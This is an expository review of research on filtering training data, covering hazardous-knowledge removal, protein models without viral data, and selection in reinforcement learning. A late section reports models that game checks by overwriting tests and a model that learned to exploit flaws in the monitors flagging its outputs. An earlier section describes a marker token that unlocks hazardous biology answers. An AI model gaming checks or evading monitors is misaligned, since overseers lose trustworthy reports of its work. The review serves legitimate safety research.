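A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more text. Suppose a strict filter removes 98% of medical tokens and 40% of all others. A large model may still learn most other subjects from the remaining 60%, but the 2% of medical text left may be too little to learn medicine. In experiments on models with up to 521 million parameters, stricter thresholds gave a better balance between high loss on medical text and low loss on retained text as models grew. But at any given size, they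 raised the loss on retained text.

Token classifiers did not depend heavily on precise labels. Those trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. A large token classifier trained on labels from a much weaker one could also outperform it, which a document classifier could not do.

Timing mattered more, since loss masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start. A developer who filters only the last stage of pretraining should therefore expect a much weaker effect.

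### Marking hazardous sentences

Token filtering prevents the model from learning from the text the filter labels. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) instead train the model on hazardous text and teach it when not to use what it has learned, a method they call Token Inoculation.

One method continues pretraining instruction-following models on papers about hazardous biology, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence, and then fine-tunes them on hazardous questions. The model learns to answer when the marker comes before the answer and to refuse when there is no marker. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker, so the model should refuse by default. The knowledge is still in the weights, so the method is meant only for models that a company runs on its own servers.

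The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio and on a subset of MMLU covering biology, virology and all subjects outside science and mathematics. Refusals count as wrong answers, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 17.9% | 79.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 26.4% | 75.8% | 71.0% |
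| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6% | 17.4% | 63.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8% | 30.2% | 71.9% | 56.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 22.1% | 73.2% | 74.1% |

The side effects vary widely. The largest Qwen model kept 93% of its MMLU score, while the smallest Qwen model and the Llama model each kept only 78%. Even the largest Qwen model, when it had to write its own answers, refused 30% of the ordinary virology questions from MMLU, along with 88% of hazardous questions. A model trained to refuse without the marked answers had worse side effects, refusing 48% of the virology questions and 95% of the hazardous ones.

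Lee and colleagues also varied the share of correct answers in the marked fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, though the rank correlation was only moderate (0.54).

This seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, whose model refused more reliably when it had learned less. But their model only had to refuse medical questions as a whole, while Lee's had to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Token-filtered models had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that such fine distinctions require some knowledge of the subject.

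### Confining knowledge to separate modules

Roland and colleagues developed the method that Anthropic describes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which stores each sensitive subject in a small module that developers can switch off. Each layer of the model contains a large shared block, *E*₁, and a smaller module for each sensitive subject. Their outputs add up:

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m_N* *E_N*(*h*_in).

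Here *h*_in and *h*_out are the activations entering and leaving that part of the layer, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and always learns from them. The shared parts learn from them only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Most virology knowledge therefore ends up in the module.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. One training run produced a model that could act as five versions, one with no sensitive subjects and four with one sensitive subject each. Producing the same five versions by filtering took five runs.

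Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is the inverse of the slowdown. On general text, filtering had a ratio of 0.99, a slowdown of about 1.01, and the modular model's ratio was close to that. But the sensitive subjects made up only 1% of the data, so filtering removed little. In a test on children's stories divided by topic, the ratio on retained general topics was 0.96 with filtering and 0.94 with modules.

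The modules had a clear advantage when half of the training data had no labels. On the sensitive subjects, the compute ratio (lower is better) was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. The filter treats unlabelled text as harmless, so the model learns from any sensitive material in it. All parts of the modular model learn from unlabelled text too, but the researchers believe that a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from new virology papers.

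The modules make the model slightly larger and training more complicated. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, and they don't know whether the separation would remain after the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Active suppression

Glarou and Jaggi filter out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, take one step that raises the loss on some of the removed documents. This active suppression is meant to make medicine harder to relearn. With it, their largest model needed about 20 times as much further training on medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone.

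At 1.03 billion parameters, suppression raised the loss on medical answers by 4.09, more than token filtering did. It raised the loss on biology answers by only 0.59 and on general text by 0.01. At 113 million parameters, suppression was less selective and raised the loss on biology answers by 1.01, compared with 0.80 for token filtering. Suppression increases training compute by about 2% and memory by between a third and a half.

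Suppression can have far worse side effects if developers implement it carelessly. Training software uses running averages of past updates to decide how to change the weights. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same averages for ordinary and suppression steps in a small model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when they used separate averages.

Classification errors also do more harm in suppression than in filtering. If a filter wrongly removes a harmless biology page, the model doesn't learn from it, but suppressing the page trains the model to predict such text badly. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used only the highest-scoring documents for suppression, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%.

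## Removing viral proteins from protein models

Protein language models train on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. The model treats each letter as a token, and during training it predicts hidden letters from the rest of the string.

These predictions reflect what evolution allows. If a position holds the same amino acid in hundreds of related proteins, a change there probably breaks something, and a well-trained model gives other amino acids a low probability. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate which mutations a protein will tolerate. Such estimates could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data.

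Protein databases name the organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can find nearly all the viral sequences without a keyword list or a classifier. Because there are few labelling errors, an experiment can show more directly what a model loses when it never trains on a subject.

### ESM3-open and Evo 2

ESM3-open is a model with 1.4 billion parameters that designs proteins from partial descriptions of their sequence, structure and function. According to Biohub's model page, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences, about 0.4% of a collection of 2.78 billion natural proteins.

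The developers also trained an unfiltered model with the same amount of compute. They ranked mutations by effect with each model and calculated the rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Filtering reduced the correlation from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on other proteins. A standard table of amino-acid substitutions, which contains no information about any particular protein family, does about as well on viral proteins as the filtered model.

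Predictions of the three-dimensional structure of viral proteins suffered less. Their accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a larger model that reads DNA, in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), but kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Anyone can download Evo 2, and the team did not want it to help people design viruses that cause human disease.

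Evo 2 predicted the DNA of eukaryotic viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when the team tried to make it generate such proteins, its output was effectively random. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, these results don't show how much of the weakness came from the filter, or whether the filter harmed the model elsewhere.

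### Four filters and five model sizes

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, and trained the models on data from UniRef50, a public collection that groups similar proteins and provides one representative of each group.

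The researchers built four filters, each of which removes everything the narrower ones do.

| The filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The broadest filter removes a protein if at least 30% of its amino acids match those of a viral protein when the two are lined up. This also removes non-viral proteins, because viruses and cells have some related proteins.

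Every model trained for 150,000 steps on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size or filter. The filtered models therefore repeat some data, but the extra repetition is only about 5% even with the broadest filter. The team trained models with all four filters at the four smaller sizes, but with only the two broadest filters at 3 billion parameters.

### Three measures of ability

The simplest measure is loss on proteins the models did not train on. The researchers hid one amino acid at a time, had the model predict it from the rest of the protein, and averaged the loss over all positions. Giving all 20 amino acids equal probability results in a loss of about 3.0 nats. The test set had 5,161 viral proteins and 3,000 non-viral proteins.

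For the effect of mutations, the researchers used published experiments in which laboratories had made many variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. The model scores a mutation by comparing two probabilities at the same position:

score = log *p*(new amino acid) − log *p*(original amino acid).

If the model gives the original a probability of 0.6 and the replacement 0.03, the score is −3.0, which suggests a harmful change. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between scores and measurements for each experiment, then averaged the correlations over 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

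The last measure concerns a protein's shape. A protein folds, so amino acids far apart in the chain can touch. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find these contacts from the model's attention weights, which control how much each position draws on the others. They counted only pairs at least 24 positions apart. For a protein with 200 amino acids, for example, they took the classifier's 200 most confident guesses and calculated the share that were correct. They ran the test on 1,403 viral proteins and the same number of non-viral proteins of similar length.

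### The effect of removing all viruses

The table shows how models trained without viral proteins, but with similar proteins from other organisms, differed from unfiltered models of the same size. All the numbers are for viral proteins.

| Parameters | Loss (nats) | Mutation correlation | Contact accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | – |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | – |
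| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

At 3 billion parameters, a rise of 0.173 nats means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model does. The drop in mutation correlation is statistically clear only for the two largest models. It agrees with the result for ESM3-open, a 1.4-billion-parameter model between those two in size, whose correlation fell by 0.11.

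Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. At every model size, the filtered model's loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's, and its mutation correlation differed by less than 0.009. Viral proteins were less than 1% of the training data, and evidently a model learns little from them about other proteins that it can't learn from the rest of the data.

Non-viral contact prediction improved by 0.73 percentage points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion. The improvement is significant across the tested proteins, but that test doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. At 650 million parameters, the effect of the four filters on non-viral contacts ranged from a loss of 0.57 points to a gain of 0.73, with no obvious reason why some would hurt and others help. Repeat runs would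 be needed to show that removing viral proteins helps.

### Why the loss grows with model size

The filtered models improved at viral proteins as their size increased, but less than the unfiltered ones. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered model, or 36% as much. This share is uncertain because there were so few viral experiments (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one (interval 96% to 103%).

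The explanation Roland and colleagues suggested for the same trend in text models may apply here too. A model can learn general patterns from any protein, such as which amino acids can replace each other, but it needs examples of a particular family to learn the details of that family that larger models have room for.

The 36% is what larger models learned about viruses from other organisms. How much carries over seems to depend on the task. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, meaning how well the protein does its job. Stability depends on physical rules common to all proteins, whereas fitness can depend on how a virus interacts with its host. However, only six of the viral experiments measured stability, and they involved different proteins from the fitness experiments.

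Longer training also widened the gap. For 650-million-parameter models tested on a larger set of held-out proteins, removing all viral proteins from training raised loss on viral proteins by 0.038 nats after 25,000 steps and by 0.107 nats after 150,000. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so the results may understate the effect on a fully trained model. The difference on non-viral proteins stayed below 0.006 nats throughout.

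### Where the loss falls

ESM-2 models learn little about most viruses, so filtering has little knowledge to remove. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin et al., 2026) found that models in the wider ESM family represent viral proteins as intermediate between ordinary cellular proteins and random sequences. Larger models reduced this difference much more for some virus families than for others.

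Retroviruses are the main exception. The unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.05 nats on retroviral proteins, compared with 1.64 on the next best family. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viruses, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. Across 30 groups of viruses, filtering tended to do more damage to predictions for the groups that the unfiltered model predicted better, with a rank correlation of about 0.52 at 3 billion parameters. The researchers measured the original performance and the damage on separate halves of each group, so an unusually easy set of test proteins could not create this correlation by itself.

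Retroviruses also account for just over half of the total decline in the mutation results. In the six experiments on retroviral proteins, the average correlation fell by 0.342, and no other family showed a clear drop. Excluding these six reduces the average drop from 0.124 to about 0.07 across the remaining 25 experiments.

The headline numbers therefore depend heavily on which viruses are in the test. The researchers sampled proteins from several groups of viruses to measure each group separately, which gave human viruses more weight in the test than they have in the data. The table shows this for the 650-million-parameter model.

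| Viruses | Share of removed viral sequences | Share of viral test proteins | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteriophages and unclassified viruses | 70% | 28% | 0.03 |
| Other families that infect eukaryotes | 17% | 29% | 0.03 |
| Families that infect humans | 13% | 43% | 0.25 |

Weighting each group by its share of the removed sequences would lower the average rise in loss from 0.125 nats to about 0.06. Among human viruses, loss rose by 0.36 nats in the group that contains most of the retroviruses, but by only 0.07 in a group of pathogens on official biosecurity lists. The rise was smaller for the listed pathogens apparently because the unfiltered model was already not very good at predicting them.

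### What a broader filter adds

At 650 million parameters, a filter that removed only the viral families that infect humans raised loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences but raised loss by 0.161 nats, 1.6 times as much. The narrower filter produces most of the average increase because it already removes the retroviruses.

In contact prediction, by contrast, the narrow filter reduced accuracy on viral proteins by 0.41 percentage points and the broadest filter reduced it by 3.60. The test proteins came from a database of known structures and probably included a wider mix of viruses, many of which the narrow filter leaves in the training data.

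Removing the non-viral relatives of viral proteins, as well as the viral proteins themselves, had a larger effect in larger models. Compared with removing viral proteins alone, it increased the loss on viral proteins by almost nothing at 8 million parameters, 0.036 nats at 650 million and 0.086 nats at 3 billion. A large model can evidently learn something about viral proteins from related proteins in cells.

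This step discards about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that are related to viral ones, so it seems the most likely step to harm performance in the retain domain. Average loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, but the average could hide harm to performance on these relatives, which make up about 4% of the non-viral data. If they were also 4% of the test proteins and their loss rose by 0.1 nats, the average would rise by only 0.004 nats. A separate test on cellular proteins with viral relatives would show whether the model does worse on them.

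Narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed. Results for families that remained in the training data changed little, except for some families with too few test proteins to give a reliable average. A developer can therefore choose fairly precisely which viruses a model will be weak on. Maiwald and colleagues also found that the effect of filtering was not durable, and they do not consider it a robust safeguard by itself.

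ESM-2 is a weak model to test this on, because other protein models predict viral proteins better and may lose more from filtering. The agreement with ESM3-open is some evidence that the result holds for other designs, but only for mutations and at one size. The three measures are also proxies, and none of them shows how much a model could help someone cause harm, or how much a filter would hinder a scientist who studies viruses.

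### The cost to virology

The study counts every viral protein as part of the forget domain, so it treats worse performance on viruses as success. Virologists might disagree, since predictions about viral mutations can help researchers develop vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Protein language models can also help work out which species a virus infects. *Prediction of virus-host associations using protein language models and multiple instance learning* introduces *EvoMIL*, a tool that does this using numerical representations of viral proteins from ESM-1b, an earlier protein model. Its developers tested it on 22 prokaryotic hosts, such as bacteria, and 36 eukaryotic ones. For viruses that infect humans, it scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

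That score may be too optimistic. *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information* reports that about 1% of ESM-1b's training data was viral, so the model may have been trained on some of the test viruses. A model trained without viral proteins would allow a fairer test but might make the tool less accurate.

It is hard to predict from a filtered model's loss how much less accurate a specialised tool built on that model would be. Bigot and colleagues found that a model's representations contain information about viral proteins that its prediction error does not capture. Such a tool might therefore still work reasonably well, but none of these studies tried to build one.

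A narrow filter would harm less of this research. Removing only the viral families that infect humans leaves 87% of the viral sequences in the training data, including those of the bacteriophages that some doctors use against bacterial infections. But it still removes the sequences that researchers working on human vaccines need.

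## Keeping only a model's successful outputs

Besides filtering material that existed before training, developers filter what a model writes during training, usually by keeping only the answers that pass a check. This makes the model more likely to get a problem right on its first attempt. It can also make the model less likely to find a solution in hundreds of attempts, because most of the answers that pass come from problems it already solves easily.

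### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, a model answers each problem several times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and developers fine-tune a model on the rest. In mathematics, the checker usually compares the final answer with a known solution. The answers can come from a different model than the one being fine-tuned. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a version in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes them.

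Suppose a model attempts each problem eight times. A problem it solves half the time yields four kept answers on average. A problem it solves 2% of the time yields an average of 0.16, with about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98^8) of yielding any. With 100 problems of each kind, the easier ones supply about 400 kept answers and the harder ones about 16. The harder problems therefore fall from half of the original set to about 4% of the training data, and about 85 of them are missing from it entirely.

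*DART-Math* (2024) found this bias in a real dataset built by rejection sampling from a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The hardest level had the most problems in the original collection, but sampling kept no answers for more than half of them, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of the kept answers. The cause was probably too few attempts rather than a lack of ability, since the models in the study could correctly answer more than 99% of similar test problems given enough tries.

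Rejection sampling discards failed attempts, even though they also contain information. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) points out that a model sometimes repeats the same wrong answer, which suggests a systematic misunderstanding. On other problems its wrong answers are scattered, which suggests that it goes wrong at different steps.

Reinforcement learning with a checker is closely related, but it uses the failures too. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt receives the weight

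*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *r_i* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and std is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If four of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, so GRPO gives a rare success extra weight. But if all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Like rejection sampling, GRPO can reinforce a solution only after the model has found it.

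### Success in one attempt and in many

*Pass@k* is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. To estimate it, they usually collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one success:

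1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@*k* at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
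| Before training | 16% | 55% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Pass@1 matters to someone who asks a chatbot a single question, while pass@256 matters to a programmer who can run tests on 256 candidate programs and keep one that works.

### Evidence that training narrows a model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

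The team also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier test.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
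| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the end of training, pass@256 on Omni-MATH had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in pass@256. The loss also depended on the training method. When the team compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, pass@256 on these problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three algorithms matched or slightly beat the original model.

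Yue and colleagues compared which of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the models solved before and after training. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of them at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its original had missed and missed four that the original had solved.

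By contrast, a Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger reasoning model, did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given. Selecting among a model's own answers changes how often it uses the methods it already has. Rejection sampling from a stronger model may still favour easy problems, but it can also teach the student methods it lacked.

### Disputes over the result

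With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had scored the same trained model on AIME questions by final answer alone, and found that the base model overtook it given enough attempts.

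Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Yue's team read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions. The original model gave at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

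Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a falling total can hide real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems and tracked the test problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the other problems became unsolvable. The gains may be slightly overstated, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one.

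*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning could also expand the range of problems a model can solve by making each step of a long solution more reliable. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 12% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, without having learned any new kind of step.

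Experiments have produced different results on what a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model learned to combine information from its memory with information in the prompt if it had already learned each skill separately. Its advantage over the model before reinforcement learning persisted up to 512 attempts. Without sufficient separate skills, the advantage had almost vanished by 32 attempts. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of algebra problems, reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems as well as the separate skills.

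The effect of longer training is also unsettled. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a model's range narrows at first but can widen if training continues long enough. But in both runs described above, pass@256 fell as training went on. Each run used a small model and a single collection of problems, so they don't rule out a later recovery with more varied training.

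*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close a problem is to the limit of the model's ability, which fits most of these results. Training mainly makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and sometimes lets it solve problems just beyond its ability. Whether the total number of problems it can solve rises or falls depends on how many it rarely solved before training and no longer solves afterward.

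### Why rare successes disappear

GRPO does not reward wrong answers, but a model trained with it can still lose its ability to solve hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that the cause is the small number of attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts contains no success with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. For *p* = 1% and *G* = 8, that is 92%, so the model usually learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and makes the model favour the methods that work there. The rare solution may become too unlikely to appear before training can reinforce it.

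Yuan and colleagues add that most of the training effort goes to problems that no longer need it. The rate at which pass@*k* rises as *p* rises is

*k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1).

For *k* = 256, this is about 20 when *p* is 1% and practically zero when *p* is 12.5%. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is therefore almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts, so further training on that problem can improve pass@1 but cannot noticeably improve pass@256.

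In the experiment, problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight. Most of the benefit came in the first five passes over the data. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two harder tests, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### Keeping rare successes and hard problems

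The simplest remedy for rejection sampling is to attempt harder problems more times. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes three rounds of 2, 10 and 100 attempts, with later rounds concentrating on harder problems. A problem with a 2% success rate that went through all three rounds would have a 90% chance of producing at least one correct answer, compared with 15% for eight attempts. The extra attempts use more compute, but only on the problems that need them.

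Yuan and colleagues tested several changes to reinforcement learning. One gives failures more weight relative to successes. They then tried stopping this version early, or ignoring problems that the model solves at least six times in eight. Their own method also gives failures more weight, but concentrates on problems with few successes. Its formula gives a problem a weight of 6.0 if the model fails all eight attempts, 2.1 if it succeeds once, 0.7 if twice and 0.2 if three times, and the method ignores problems with four or more successes.

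| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| More weight on failures, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| The same, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| The same, ignoring easy problems | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Focus on problems with few successes | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

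A basic form of reinforcement learning, without any of these changes, lowered pass@256 to 68.7% on OlympiadBench and 72.4% on MinervaMath. All four versions in the table scored higher, and the last one preserved the original model's pass@256. Its pass@1 was between one and two points lower than that of the longest training run. A developer whose users see only one answer might reasonably prefer the longest run.

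The results also show that failures can be useful even when there is no success to compare them with. The method of Yuan and colleagues gives each wrong answer a fixed penalty. Making common wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for everything else, including the right answer. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the two difficult tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the usual argument that problems without a correct attempt provide no signal, which is true of GRPO, where equal scores cancel out, but not of the fixed-penalty method.

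Zhou proposes a different objective for problems the original model rarely solves. Training penalises changes in how the model answers them, so that it is more likely to keep its rare solutions. This can preserve an ability the model already has, but it can't create a new one.

### Repeated rounds of selection

Developers can repeat the process by having the newly trained model write the next set of answers. Selection also happens without a developer planning it. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, users choose their favorite, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets used to train later models.

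Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this loop continues. In their model, people compare *K* outputs and choose one with a probability that rises with its reward *r*, a number that expresses how much they like it. If *K* is very large and each new model copies the selected outputs perfectly, then

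*p*_(*t*+1)(*x*) = *p_t*(*x*) · *e*^(*r*(*x*)) / (average of *e*^*r* over the outputs of round *t*),

where *p_t*(*x*) is the probability that the model of round *t* produces output *x*. Suppose a model starts by drawing equal numbers of landscapes and portraits, and landscapes have a reward one unit higher. The ratio of landscapes to portraits is about 2.7 to 1 after one round and 148 to 1 after five. Small preferences grow exponentially, and eventually only outputs with the highest reward remain.

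In theory, outputs with the same reward keep their original proportions, so if a checker only marks mathematical answers right or wrong, every correct method for a problem should survive. The narrowing in real language models must come from something the theory leaves out. This agrees with Zhou, who finds that unlimited sampling would make every correct solution more likely, and attributes the narrowing to the small number of attempts.

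Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500. When they favoured images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In a second test, they favoured images that the classifier confidently assigned to a class, whichever class it was. The proportions of the ten classes still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

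Adding real images back in every round prevented most of this. With two thirds real images and one third selected ones, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose at first before levelling off. The real images therefore limit both the loss of variety and how far selection can raise the reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to people whose tastes change as they see more of a model's output, and finds that preferences can drift and variety can collapse.

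### Wrong answers that pass the check

Passing a checker is a proxy for giving a good answer, and a model may find ways to pass without doing the task. A programming model might overwrite the tests for its code. Developers can discard the cheating they detect, but the cheating they miss may still teach the model to cheat. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 300 cheat and pass, 100 pass honestly and 600 fail. A filter that catches 90% of the cheating leaves 30 cheating answers among the 130 kept, or 23%. If the problems are harder and only 20 attempts pass honestly, while 300 still cheat and pass, the same filter leaves 30 cheating answers among 50, or 60%.

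*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied this problem with Qwen3-4B. The main programming experiment penalised flagged outputs rather than discarding them. Most runs still ended in cheating, because the model learned to exploit systematic flaws in the monitors that flagged its outputs. With a language model as the judge, honest performance ended only slightly above its starting level and far below that of a model trained on the same tasks with the loophole closed. The model improved less at programming because it practised passing dishonestly, which doesn't teach it to program.

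Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems in training reduced cheating. This conflicts with the remedies for lost variety, which concentrate on problems the model rarely solves. Dishonest passes are most likely to outnumber honest ones on those problems, so a developer who trains more on them needs a more reliable checker.

### Traits that the filter cannot see

Every answer in a self-generated dataset comes from the same model, and a filter can discard only the differences it can recognise. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model may pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes took on the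 obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and answering in a playful, cat-themed style.

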